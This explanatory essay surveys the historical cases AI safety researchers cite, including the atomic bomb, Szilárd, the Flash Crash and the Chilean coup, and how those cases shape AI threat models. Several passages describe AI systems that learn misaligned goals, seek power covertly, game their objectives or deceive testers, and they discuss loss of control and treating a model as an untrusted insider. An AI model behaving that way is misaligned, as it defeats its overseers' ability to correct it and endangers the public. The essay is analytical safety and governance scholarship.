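# The historical cases AI safety researchers cite, and how those cases shape their threat models

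## How a historical case enters an argument about AI risk

AI safety is the study of how artificial intelligence could cause harm on a very large scale and how to prevent it. In 2025 the organisations devoted to it employed somewhat over a thousand people, not counting many academics who work on the subject in ordinary university departments. Technical researchers try to build AI systems that do what their developers intend, and to contain systems that do not. Many of them work at the companies that make the most capable systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Governance researchers study the norms and institutions that shape how people build and deploy AI (Dafoe 2022, *AI Governance*). They work at universities, in government and at institutes such as RAND and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Both groups publish papers and argue in public on web forums, chiefly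 LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the Effective Altruism Forum.

The catastrophe that worries many AI safety researchers most has no precedent. Bostrom (2002) gave the classic statement of this difficulty in *Existential Risks*, which defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. People learned to cope with epidemics, earthquakes and industrial disasters such as Chernobyl by trial and error, but an existential disaster would allow no second trial. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe a version of this problem for developers, which they call an "evidence dilemma". Google DeepMind has to prepare for severe harms before it has clear evidence of the capabilities that would produce them.

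So researchers borrow evidence from history. Bostrom observes in the same paper that people predicted the nuclear arms race and it happened anyway, which is a reason to doubt that foresight alone would prevent a race in some later technology. *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reports a more deliberate attempt. MIRI, one of the field's oldest groups, asked Jonah Sinick to examine how policy-makers had handled past events that resembled, in some ways, the future invention of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level ability across most tasks. The practice is now routine enough that LawAI's literature review *Advanced AI Governance* lists historical case studies beside theory, abstract models and wargames as ways of characterising the problem.

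Here, a historical case is a past episode that someone uses to explain, predict or recommend something about AI. This practice raises three questions: which cases recur in AI safety papers, courses and talks; whether the familiar cases draw attention to some failures, actors and remedies and away from others; and which informative cases the field leaves out.

### What a threat model contains

Researchers mostly cite historical cases to support or attack a threat model, an account of how AI could cause disaster. The phrase comes from computer security, where an analyst asks who might attack a system and how. Some of that meaning survives in one developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which describes threat modelling as a structured way to identify how different threat actors could use advanced AI to produce catastrophic outcomes.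 Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, objects that the term implies an attacker, while some AI risks have no clear one. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) suggests that the nearest equivalent in safety engineering is the "hazardous event", an event that can cause harm.

Technical researchers often use the term "threat model" without any attacker in mind. Shah's *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment* splits a threat model into a development model, which explains how people come to build AGI, and a risk model, which explains how AGI then leads to existential catastrophe. DeepMind's *Clarifying AI X-risk*, a 2022 forum post, describes both. In its development model, companies scale up existing methods and adjust the results with human feedback, with few fundamental innovations still to come. In its risk model, training sometimes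 rewards the wrong behaviour, and the system also learns a goal that departs from the intended one in unfamiliar situations. The system seeks power to pursue that goal and hides that it is doing so. Important people fail to understand the danger, and society responds inadequately to warning shots, which are limited harms that reveal a larger danger in time to act on it.

History provides much better evidence about some parts of an AI risk scenario than others. Many past episodes provide some evidence about how officials respond to warnings, but none provides much about whether a particular training method produces a deceptive machine.

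Four questions are enough to describe any threat model and compare it with another: what fails (a machine's goals, a company's procedures, a treaty), who acts, how fast the failure happens, and which remedy follows. The answers depend on one another. Shah and colleagues, for example, group AI risks by who, if anyone, has bad intent, because that affects the remedy. If a human user intends harm (misuse), the developer restricts access to dangerous capabilities and guards the model against theft. If an AI system knowingly acts against its developer's intent (misalignment), the developer needs better oversight in training and security measures that treat the system as an untrusted insider. Honest mistakes call for ordinary safety engineering, such as testing. Harms that arise from the interaction of many people, organisations or systems, with no single one at fault, often need new norms or institutions,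 which a developer cannot supply alone. These categories overlap, since a misaligned system might recruit a malicious person.

Speed matters because it determines whether anyone can learn from an early failure. Shah and colleagues assume that AI capabilities will not jump sharply relative to the computing power and research effort behind them, so a developer can test its safeguards as capabilities improve. They also find it plausible that AI will automate AI research, which could leave very little calendar time to notice and react to a problem.

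The choice of historical case can settle four parts of a threat model at once: what fails, who causes the failure, how quick and reversible it is, and when to act against it. Chin pairs each of six AI risks with a historical precedent. Two of the pairs concern loss of control, in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions in ways people cannot correct. The precedent for sudden loss of control is the Chilean coup of September 1973. Six months after Salvador Allende's coalition raised its share of the congressional vote to 44 percent, the armed forces, coordinating in secret, overthrew his government and began 17 years of dictatorship. The government lost control of its own military to a concealed group with its own purposes, which seized power quickly and in a way that was hard to reverse. In a threat model based on this case, nearly all the remedies must come before the event,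 so Chin wants developers to halt when their systems approach dangerous levels of automated research.

Chin's example of gradual loss of control is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010. One large sell order set off further selling by high-frequency trading algorithms, and American markets lost almost $1 trillion in value and recovered most of it in under half an hour. Nobody intended the crash, and although the fall took minutes, it followed years of handing trades over to machines. For this kind of risk, Chin looks for remedies further downstream, in how society integrates AI and provides for people it displaces from work. Chin acknowledges that neither case is a close match, since humans alone carried out the coup and nobody lost their life or autonomy in the crash. Even so, a reader who has only the coup in mind will watch for a hidden conspirator and may overlook a slow growth in dependence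 that involves no conspirator.

### From uranium to chips

Researchers usually argue from a historical case to a claim about AI by analogy. They map the case onto AI and use a feature of the case to support an inference about AI. LawAI's *AI is Like…*, a review of 55 comparisons for AI, notes that an analogy in the strict sense helps people predict or explain something, which a metaphor need not do.

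In a much-cited example, an appendix to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry and colleagues, compares AI chips to uranium. Miners extract uranium ore, processors turn it into yellowcake, and enrichment plants turn that into low-enriched or highly enriched uranium. Each stage is slow, difficult and expensive, so governments and inspectors can track who holds what. Similarly, a few factories make advanced chips, and developers use large numbers of them to train a model that falls below or above some level of capability. The inference is that governments could control AI through its scarce and traceable chips, much as they control nuclear weapons through scarce and traceable uranium. Researchers call this approach compute governance.

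Most differences between uranium and chips don't weaken the argument. Sastry and colleagues point out that a chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium, because it processes data as a centrifuge processes uranium. The inference still holds, because nuclear inspectors monitor enrichment capacity too. A difference is a disanalogy, meaning that it may block the inference, only if it affects scarcity or traceability, or opens a way around the control.

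Supply is more concentrated for AI chips than for nuclear goods, which makes chips easier to control in that respect. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, reports that each of the sensitive goods nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) still finds no alternative of comparable scale to the Taiwanese firm TSMC in the advanced packaging that leading AI chips require, and judges secret factories for such chips infeasible for now. Chips are harder to trace than nuclear material, however, because they emit no radiation for a border detector to pick up. *The Closing Window* (2026) also finds it considerably easier to track new production than chips that suppliers have already sold.

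The most serious difference is that anyone who obtains a trained model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can skip the controlled stage, because running a model takes far less computing power than training it. Nuclear history offers no obvious parallel, since access to bomb designs has often not been enough to build a bomb. This difference weakens the conclusion even though the two cases still share both features.

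### Five jobs for a case

The uranium example supports a policy. Cases are also used for other purposes, and an objection that defeats one use of a case may not affect another.

The most modest use of a historical case is as an existence proof, which shows that something can happen because it has happened once. Sastry and colleagues use the nuclear regime this way when they call it a "proof of concept" for governing a highly sought-after technology at global scale, while conceding that North Korea still got the bomb. One instance is enough for such a proof, however many contrary instances there are. Chile in 1973 shows that a concealed group of soldiers can take over a state in a short time, but it doesn't show that software could do the same, which Chin puts forward only as conceivable. Showing that something is possible also doesn't establish how likely it is.

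To estimate the probability of a future event, researchers need a reference class, the set of past events whose frequencies they base the estimate on. MIRI's inquiry into policy-makers tends toward this approach. So does AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions*, which gathered candidates by searching the internet, asking friends and colleagues, and offering a bounty for leads. One researcher then spent about half an hour on each candidate and scored it from 0 to 10 on a set of criteria, and the survey describes these ratings as highly subjective. The standing objection is that the estimate depends on which cases count as comparable. If two of ten comparable episodes ended badly, they suggest a risk of 20 percent. If a critic then shows that four of the harmless ones were not comparable, the figure rises to 33 percent, although nobody has learned anything new about AI. How the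 cases are found matters as much, because disasters are easier to find than near misses, and a list chosen by outcome hides how often the same causes led to a different result.

A case can also supply a causal mechanism. GovAI's *Who Will Govern Artificial Intelligence?* models the politics of strategically important general-purpose technologies, those with uses across the whole economy, as a contest among the state, firms and researchers, each with its own goals, resources and constraints. It compares the model with the American history of aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography, then applies it to AI. This use of history doesn't depend on how often something happened, but the mechanism may have depended on circumstances that AI lacks. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works and finds that researchers repeatedly note one such difference, that private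 industry dominates AI whereas states controlled nuclear technology from early on. Comparing several unlike cases gives some protection, because it can reveal distinctions that a single case cannot. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, compares nuclear technology with the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and finds important differences between governing physical and non-physical assets.

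Some authors use a historical case as a model for a new institution. Belfield proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check civilian nuclear programmes, and a chip agreement, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, that would bar states without certified AI regulation from importing advanced chips. This kind of argument holds only if the original institution worked and the conditions that sustained it also exist for AI. On the first point, critics in Hatz's review cite the IAEA's difficulties with enforcement. On the second, Belfield says the proposals would lose much of their motivation if developers found ways to make powerful systems without ever larger concentrations of chips.

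Lastly, a case may serve as a vivid illustration, which makes an abstract danger easy to picture but proves nothing. LawAI calls analogies "intuition pumps" for audiences with little time or expertise. The worry is that the picture alone persuades people. Comparing AI to nuclear weapons brings to mind arms races and proliferation, while comparing it to electricity brings to mind productivity and who shares in the gains. In a 2011 experiment that LawAI cites to show the size of such effects, participants who read of crime as a "beast" favoured law-and-order policies, while those who read of it as a "virus" gave more weight to public-health measures. Most of the second group still favoured law and order, but by a smaller majority.

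Hatz thinks that critics make too much of the differences between AI and nuclear weapons, because several uses of the comparison don't require the two to be very similar: borrowing concepts such as deterrence, learning from failures, and making bold proposals respectable enough to discuss. This seems right for bold proposals, since the United States put a plan for international control of atomic energy before the United Nations in 1946, which shows that governments can consider such ideas, whatever AI turns out to be like. But learning from failures does require similarity. Anyone who argues that the plan failed because it looked like an attempt to lock in American dominance, and that a similar plan for AI would fail too, is claiming that the same suspicion would arise again. That claim depends on the similarity between the two cases as much as a proposal to copy the IAEA does.

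## Which cases recur in papers, textbooks, courses and favourite books

Nobody appears to have counted the historical cases in AI safety writing as a whole. The evidence on which ones are canonical, meaning that they recur across the field's papers, courses and talks, is therefore partial. It comes from a review of papers on nuclear history, a course reading, a long overview of AI risk for general readers, reports about a favourite book, and some prominent later texts. Nuclear history appears in all of these, though that was to be expected of the review and the book, since it is their subject.

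### Forty-three works on nuclear history

The largest collection is Hatz's review of 43 works. Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the open web for English-language articles, preprints and policy reports, pairing "artificial intelligence" with nuclear terms such as "arms control", "IAEA" and "nonproliferation". Hatz then added some works from the reference lists of those that qualified. A work qualified if it was mainly about AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain. Hatz excluded works that discussed the comparison without engaging with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations, or argued only that existing treaties should cover particular uses of AI, such as autonomous weapons.

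Hatz's review can't show that nuclear cases outnumber others, because Hatz searched specifically for papers on nuclear technology and AI. Hatz writes that nuclear models appear dominant in AI governance, particularly in proposals about global catastrophe, but bases this on two other reviews of AI governance proposals. The exclusions also bias the sample, since a paper that argued only that the comparison misleads people, and recommended nothing, would have been left out.

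The review shows that "the nuclear analogy" can mean many different things. Some works cover the first years, from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the attempts at international control after the war, and present AI as another technology arriving before anyone knows how to govern it. Others cover arms races and deterrence, where the danger is rivalry between states. Other researchers look to the IAEA and arms treaties for ways to check that countries keep their promises. A relatively recent group of works deals with safety inside one country and draws on nuclear regulators, liability law for reactor accidents and the reporting of near misses. An author who invokes nuclear history may have any of these in mind, and they suggest quite different threat models.

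Even a search for nuclear terms returned other cases. Hatz counts Cold War rivalry as part of the nuclear domain, and so includes a study of the space race and the role of prestige in it. Works on domestic regulation often discuss nuclear power alongside civil aviation, pharmaceuticals and finance.

Hatz also finds a shift over time. Early studies often concentrated on the 1940s and on existential fears, while more recent ones turn to later stages such as the IAEA, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and arms control. The suggested reason is that AI has gone from a prospect to a strategic technology that governments already compete over. This is a reading of the sample, not a count by year, and there are exceptions. Comparisons with Cold War strategy, mostly about military AI, appeared by 2016, and at least one strategy paper from 2025 still goes back to the scientists who raised the first warnings.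 If the shift is real, it is likely to change what readers worry about. A reader who starts from 1943 asks whether people should build the technology and who would own it, while one who starts from 1970 assumes it exists and asks how to count it, inspect it and stop it spreading. Hatz adds that the most relevant analogy may change faster than researchers can publish.

### A reading for newcomers

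Many people first meet these cases in a course. AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* compiles five excerpts for a course run by BlueDot Impact, an organisation that trains people for work on AI safety. Three concern weapons: attempts to control atomic energy between 1943 and 1951, the tools governments use against nuclear proliferation, and a chapter from Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) on why some weapons bans hold and others fail. The fourth is about how armed forces adopted electricity. The fifth is from an article by Cass Sunstein (2007) on two environmental treaties, the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer and the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases.

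All five excerpts are about how states used or responded to a technology. None covers an industrial accident, a pandemic, a market crash or a coup. That is reasonable for a reading on governance, but a student who knew only this list would have many ideas about treaties and very few about how a company's own procedures might fail.

Unlike most lists of disasters, the compilation usefully sets successes beside failures. Scharre compares poison gas, which European armies refrained from using against each other in the Second World War, with the bombing of cities, which Germany and Britain tried but failed to avoid. Part of the explanation is that "no gas" is a simple line that everyone can see, whereas limits on bombing were a matter of degree. Sunstein compares the Montreal Protocol, which largely ended the production of ozone-depleting chemicals, with the Kyoto Protocol, which brought only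 modest steps. By his account, the United States stood to gain from complying with Montreal even if no other country did, and to lose from complying with Kyoto even if every other country did. Two cases are very few, but comparing a success with a failure can suggest what made the difference.

Electricity is the exception among these cases. American electrification took off only in the 1920s, about four decades after the dynamo and the light bulb. The US Navy took about fifteen years to integrate radio fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority on board. Early forecasters predicted electric weapons that would win wars, but much of electricity's military effect came through factories that could produce thousands of aircraft. A student who used electricity as the model for AI would expect slow, diffuse change, whereas one who used the atomic bomb would expect a sudden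 shock.

AI Safety Fundamentals also reprints an unusually frank list of disanalogies from the excerpt on atomic control. Several are familiar, such as the role of private companies. A less familiar one is that nuclear weapons gain little further strategic value once a state can be sure of striking back after an attack, while AI has no obvious plateau like this. If this is right, the case may understate how long an AI race would last. The course therefore gives students reasons to distrust the case along with the case itself, though it is unclear how many read that far or remember the list.

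### A disaster for every kind of risk

Few texts cite as many historical cases as Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside's *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023). All three worked at the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. They wrote the overview for a wide audience, unlike most of their work, and say they simplified the style and used stories for that reason. It may therefore contain more history than researchers use among themselves.

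The introduction describes an incident in October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, when American warships dropped depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. The submarine carried a nuclear torpedo, and its captain and political officer agreed to fire it. Vasili Arkhipov, the flotilla's commander, happened to be on board and talked the captain out of it. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that luck has saved humanity from nuclear war more than wisdom has, and that relying on luck again with AI would be foolish.

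They then sort the risks into four chapters. The one on malicious use begins with Aum Shinrikyo, a religious cult that wanted to bring about the end of the world but lacked the means. Its members released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995, killing 13 people. To illustrate scale, the chapter cites the Black Death, which it says killed 200 million people. It argues that AI could combine the cult's intent with the plague's reach by giving a small group the skill to engineer a pathogen. Neither case shows that combination, so this step rests on an argument about technology.

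The chapter on the AI race uses both military and commercial cases. The military example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in September 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm. It raises the question of what would have happened if a machine had been in his place. The commercial examples are the Ford Pinto, which Ford planned to design and manufacture in 25 months and whose fuel tank could explode in rear collisions; the two crashes of a Boeing airliner that together killed 346 people; and the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal, which followed years of cuts to maintenance and training.

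The Flash Crash of 2010, a half-hour stock market crash, also appears in this chapter. Chin, as the previous section described, takes it as a precedent for gradual loss of control and looks for remedies in how society absorbs AI over years. Hendrycks and colleagues take it as a precedent for a "flash war", in which automated defences in several countries retaliate against one another faster than people can step in. One of their remedies is a rule that only a human may order a nuclear launch. A simple tally of cases would mislead, because the same case can support both a slow threat model and a very fast one.

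The paper illustrates organisational risk with disasters in which, it argues, competition played little part. The space shuttle Challenger exploded in January 1986, when the space race had largely died down. Three months later, a night shift at Chernobyl, a state-run plant, mishandled a safety test. At Three Mile Island in 1979, a yellow maintenance tag covered the lights that would have shown operators that a critical valve was closed. Also in 1979, anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory at Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people.

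Together with the Pinto and the Boeing crashes, these cases come close to a designed comparison, showing that accidents happen with or without a commercial race. Most of the field uses cases less well. But some of the sorting is doubtful. A Soviet military germ laboratory in 1979 is a strange example of an organisation free from rivalry. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves say that a culture of keeping up the pace of launches overrode safety at NASA, so the agency was under some kind of pressure even if it had no competitor. They also mention organisations that run reactors, aircraft carriers and air traffic control safely for long periods, but they attach no story to them, so readers will probably remember the accidents instead.

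The chapter on rogue AIs has fewer historical cases, although this risk is described as unique to AI. The cases are mostly about people who cheat or whose goals change. In 1902 French officials in Hanoi offered a reward for rat tails, and residents cut off the tails and let the rats go. Volkswagen wrote engine software that produced low emissions only under test conditions. Germany in the 1930s illustrates how a whole society's goals can drift for the worse. A single sentence mentions how the Spanish conquistadors allied with local factions and played them off against each other.

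Other examples come from AI itself. Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, began writing hateful posts within a day of its release in 2016, and a program meant to win a boat race instead circled endlessly to collect points. In both the Hanoi rats case and the boat race, someone rewarded a measurable stand-in for the real goal and got the stand-in. The rats are therefore a good explanation of the problem, but they are much weaker evidence that a machine would go on to take power. The authors call the mechanisms in this chapter more speculative than those in earlier chapters.

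### The book on the shelf

It is harder to find out what researchers read for themselves than what they cite in papers and courses, but one book that comes up repeatedly is Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986), a history of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first nuclear weapons. *Anthropic's Claude Is Competing With ChatGPT. Even Its Builders Fear AI*, a newspaper report from July 2023, describes the book as popular among Anthropic's employees, some of whom compared themselves to Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who led the laboratory that designed the bomb. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has been known to recommend it. In Marketplace's *What our nuclear history can teach us about AI* (2023), the journalist Dylan Matthews reports that histories of the Manhattan Project had become required reading among some researchers.

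Some of this attention surely came from the film *Oppenheimer*, which opened the same month, but the interest went beyond the film. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Richard Rhodes — The making of the atomic bomb* is an interview of more than two and a half hours. The first topic on its list is the similarity between AI progress and the Manhattan Project, each described as an unprecedented and possibly apocalyptic technology in an uncertain arms race. A blogger's reading notes, *Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”* (2023), also appeared on LessWrong. They open with a 1939 letter in which Albert Einstein tells Roosevelt that a chain reaction in uranium is almost certainly achievable soon, and a 1942 letter in which the Soviet physicist Georgi Flerov tells Stalin that the sceptics' main argument is that success would be too good to be true, and nature is seldom so kind. Those letters would naturally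 appeal to people who expect powerful AI soon.

The enthusiasm lasted, and *Notes on Dark Sun*, a later LessWrong post, dates some of it to *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay series in which former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted and promoted a new Manhattan Project for AI. The post recommends Rhodes's sequel on the hydrogen bomb as a closer match to the present, because by that stage the physicists had created the technology and were scaling it up, secrets were leaking, and computing was a major bottleneck.

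In *Notes on nukes, IR, and AI from Arsenals of Folly*, a writer who works on AI governance also prefers the sequel. The writer can see why people who build AI like the first book, since so much of it is about doing science and engineering and thinking about the consequences. But the writer found the last few chapters powerful, where scientists and policy-makers begin to grapple with what the weapon means for world politics. Engineers and governance researchers can therefore take different cases from the same favourite book.

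None of these accounts includes a count of readers, and they come from journalists and enthusiasts, who notice a book because other people are talking about it. They show that the Manhattan Project was a common reference in at least one leading company and on the forums by 2023, but not how any particular reader's views changed.

### Four later texts

Prominent texts from 2024 onwards still cite the nuclear cases and add others. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which Hendrycks also co-wrote, adapts the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. In Hatz's summary, rival powers would deter each other from seeking dominance through AI because each could sabotage the other's AI infrastructure. Aschenbrenner uses the Manhattan Project both to forecast how a government will organise AI development and to recommend that it do so.

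Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of MIRI, go further back in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to The Spectator's *The end is nigh*, the book describes the Aztecs confidently awaiting the Spanish, unaware that guns exist, to convey that a more advanced mind may have ways of killing that its victims can't imagine. It also has six pages on imaginary alien birds that keep stones in their nests, to explain how an intelligent being could hold values unlike ours. The book uses the real episode and the invented one in similar ways, which suggests the Aztecs are there mainly as illustration, although their case also shows that such a surprise has actually happened.

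Amodei's essay "The Adolescence of Technology", about 20,000 words long, appeared in January 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*). The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* lists five dangers in it: rogue AI systems, misuse for mass destruction, authoritarian capture, economic disruption and extreme concentration of wealth. For the last of these, Amodei cites the Gilded Age, the period of rapid American industrial growth in the late nineteenth century. In a passage quoted in *Soup of numbers and operations*, a personal blog, he describes Rockefeller and Carnegie as rich men who felt a strong obligation to society, and asks those who profit most from AI to give away wealth and power in the same spirit. Unlike most cases in this literature, which are warnings, this one is a model to copy, and the remedy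 it suggests is voluntary.

The table sets these beside the earlier texts.

| Text | Historical case | Risk or claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fundamentals | Atomic control, 1943–51; non-proliferation; weapons bans | States fail to agree on limits, or agree and hold to them |
| AI Safety Fundamentals | Military use of electricity | Large effects arrive slowly and across the whole economy |
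| AI Safety Fundamentals | Montreal and Kyoto protocols | Agreements depend on each state's own gains |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Cuban Missile Crisis | Survival comes to depend on luck |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Aum Shinrikyo; Black Death | Misuse by a small group, at the scale of a pandemic |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Petrov; 2010 Flash Crash | Automated escalation between armed forces |
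| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ford Pinto; Boeing crashes; Bhopal | Commercial pressure undercuts safety |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Challenger; Chernobyl; Three Mile Island; Sverdlovsk | Accidents in complex organisations |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Hanoi rats; Volkswagen; conquistadors | AI games its goals, deceives testers or gains power through allies |
| Chin | Chilean coup of 1973; 2010 Flash Crash | Sudden and gradual loss of control |
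| Aschenbrenner | Manhattan Project | Governments will, and should, organise AI development as a state project |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Mutual assured destruction | One power's bid for dominance through AI |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Aztecs and Spaniards | AI kills by means its victims don't foresee |
| Amodei | Rockefeller and Carnegie | Extreme concentration of wealth |

Nuclear and Cold War episodes appear in four of the seven texts, supporting arguments about subjects as different as treaty design and the future of government. The industrial accidents all come from Hendrycks and colleagues, who use some to illustrate commercial pressure and others to illustrate organisational carelessness. The texts overlap least in the cases they cite for loss of control. Apart from the Spanish conquests, hardly any of these appears in more than one text for the same purpose. The seven texts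 were picked for their prominence and are far too few for percentages. A proper count would need a sample of texts chosen without regard to the historical cases they cite, and would have to record every case in them.

### How a case gets around

The community itself may partly explain why the same few episodes recur. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue that people drawn to effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources), longtermism and the study of existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They examine how it sustains itself through web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. Their paper opens with an imagined computer science student who joins a club, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*,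 finds the forums, takes a job building language models and spends evenings on safety papers that other members have posted.

The study covers ideas in general and doesn't trace any historical case, but the cases in this section spread by similar routes. One set reached students through a course, and the notes on Rhodes's books reached readers through LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes how small this world is. Many researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area have close friends or partners in the same office or at a leading AI company, a tight circle of donors pays for much of the training, and LessWrong has become the de facto meeting place for people who work on alignment. Applications to one training programme, MATS, rose about twentyfold in three years, so a growing number of newcomers want to learn the field from the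 people already in it.

Shared forums and courses can't fully explain why AI safety researchers compare AI with the atomic bomb. Politicians and newspapers make the same comparison, and the film *Oppenheimer*, released in July 2023, might have suggested it to anyone who saw it. Forums and courses would better explain the spread of a case that few outsiders know, such as Arkhipov's submarine, but nobody seems to have traced how such a case spread.

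Critics of the AI safety community cite historical cases too. In a paper described by Transformer, some of them compare research on "scheming", in which AI systems covertly pursue their own goals, with the attempts fifty years ago to teach language to apes. They think a close-knit group of researchers saw what it hoped to see in the apes, and that a similarly close-knit group worried about rogue AI could make the same mistake with machines. They take the risk itself seriously and use the case to argue for stricter experiments.

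## The making of the atomic bomb, 1933 to 1951

AI safety researchers have studied the making of the atomic bomb in unusual detail. They are most interested in the years before Hiroshima, when a few physicists but almost nobody in government could see that an extraordinarily powerful weapon might be possible. Researchers who see a parallel with AI conclude that people who foresee a decisive technology have to act before governments understand it, and that choices about what to publish and whom to warn may have effects for decades.

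The bomb is also a convenient case because all five major powers of the Second World War tried to build one. The philosopher Toby Ord points out in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022) that this makes it something of a natural experiment. He recommends reading the history as a traveller's account of a nearby country rather than as a map. Unlike the bomb, AI is not a weapon, and the world is not now on the brink of total war.

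### Szilárd's foresight

Leó Szilárd, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany when Hitler took power, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in London in 1933. If a neutron hitting an atom released two more neutrons, each of those could hit another atom, and the reaction would multiply. A day earlier, Ernest Rutherford, the leading atomic scientist of the time, had given a lecture dismissing the hope of useful atomic power. Szilárd applied for a patent in 1934 and in 1936 gave it to the British Admiralty, which kept it secret.

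AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016) explains why Szilárd's case appealed to people working on AI safety. Their efforts seemed discouraging because the danger was new, eminent scientists were unconcerned, the prediction was complicated, the work had little other use, there was almost no feedback, and the work began fifteen years or more before the expected event. Very few successful efforts in history had all of these features. That might mean such efforts usually fail, or only that people rarely make them. Szilárd's patent was a reasonably good match, although the bomb arrived only eleven years later.

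Katja Grace investigated whether Szilárd had really predicted the bomb and reduced the danger. She credits him with a good deal of foresight, according to the summary in MIRI's *New report* (2015). He expected a chain reaction to be possible, thought it could produce bombs thousands of times more powerful than existing ones, and saw that they might matter in a conflict with Germany. But his patent neither kept the technology secret nor interested the military.

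Szilárd's foresight looks less impressive on closer inspection. The historian Alex Wellerstein told Grace, in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, that Szilárd knew of no reaction that would behave as the patent required, and wanted to begin his search with iridium, fifteen elements away from uranium. Wellerstein calls him "half-crank and half-visionary", and sees no good reason for anyone in 1934 to have thought the idea would work. People remember Szilárd because he turned out to be right, but an official in 1934 had no way to tell him from the cranks. This is a problem for anyone who cites him to argue that governments should listen to early warnings about AI.

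Szilárd's position changed in January 1939, when he learned in New York of fission, a reaction that might release enough neutrons to sustain a chain reaction. He asked other physicists to keep quiet about it. *Scientists with a secret* (1976), a Physics Today article by the historian Spencer Weart, reports that Enrico Fermi's first response was "Nuts!" Szilárd later recalled that both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilárd took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions. Ord reports the same misunderstanding at a 2015 conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico, where AI researchers thought the conservative assumption was slow progress and safety researchers thought it was fast progress.

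Fermi agreed in March 1939 to withhold his fission results, after Szilárd and Edward Teller outvoted him. In Paris, Frédéric Joliot-Curie refused to do the same, and his team published two papers in *Nature* that spring. The second, on 22 April, showed that fission released enough neutrons for a chain reaction. A week later German officials held a secret meeting on fission. Ord uses the episode to illustrate the "unilateralist's curse", in which any one of several people can publish a finding or release a technology, so whoever is most optimistic about the consequences decides for everyone, even if most of the others think it unwise. The suggested remedy is to accept a vote, as Fermi did.

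The campaign was more successful in 1940, when, by Weart's account, the physicists' self-censorship became fairly complete. Louis Turner held back a paper on what proved to be the route to plutonium. Fermi withheld his finding that graphite could slow neutrons well enough for a reactor. German scientists had measured graphite badly and relied instead on heavy water, from a single supply that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. It is unclear how much secrecy contributed to this, because Soviet scientists published accurate figures for graphite in a prominent journal and the Germans apparently never noticed. The silence also alerted Soviet physicists, who inferred in 1940 that there was an American bomb project because well-known names had vanished from the journals.

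According to Hatz's summary, Grace judged Szilárd's success limited or ambiguous at best. His secrecy campaign probably slowed the German project, but the Germans fell far behind for unrelated reasons. The letter to Roosevelt that he arranged with Albert Einstein in 1939 led to a committee, but in Grace's view the committee did not cause the later acceleration of the American project. British scientists prompted that acceleration by concluding in July 1941 that a bomb was feasible. The committee's chairman filed the British report away, and Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist, had to fly over and persuade the Americans in person. By Ord's figures, the United States spent about $15 million on the bomb in the three years before its major commitment in late 1942 and $1.8 billion in the three years after.

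Ord still ranks Szilárd among the most influential individuals in the making of the bomb. Wellerstein thinks popular histories exaggerate the influence of such people. He sees Szilárd's main legacy as institutional, because his campaign accustomed physicists to screening papers, a practice that gradually turned into government and then military secrecy. The people who set up the early censorship expected it to be temporary. This is mixed encouragement for researchers hoping to influence AI, since Szilárd did not intend the most lasting thing he helped create.

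Legal proposals now draw on his example. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) cites the physicists' self-censorship, and the Atomic Energy Act that followed, as precedents for classifying sensitive AI research even when private researchers do it. The same paper notes that the basic science of the bomb was already public and that building one required infrastructure. This somewhat weakens the precedent, because if other countries were held back by a lack of uranium and factories, the history supports controlling chips more than it supports classifying research.

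### Spies at Los Alamos

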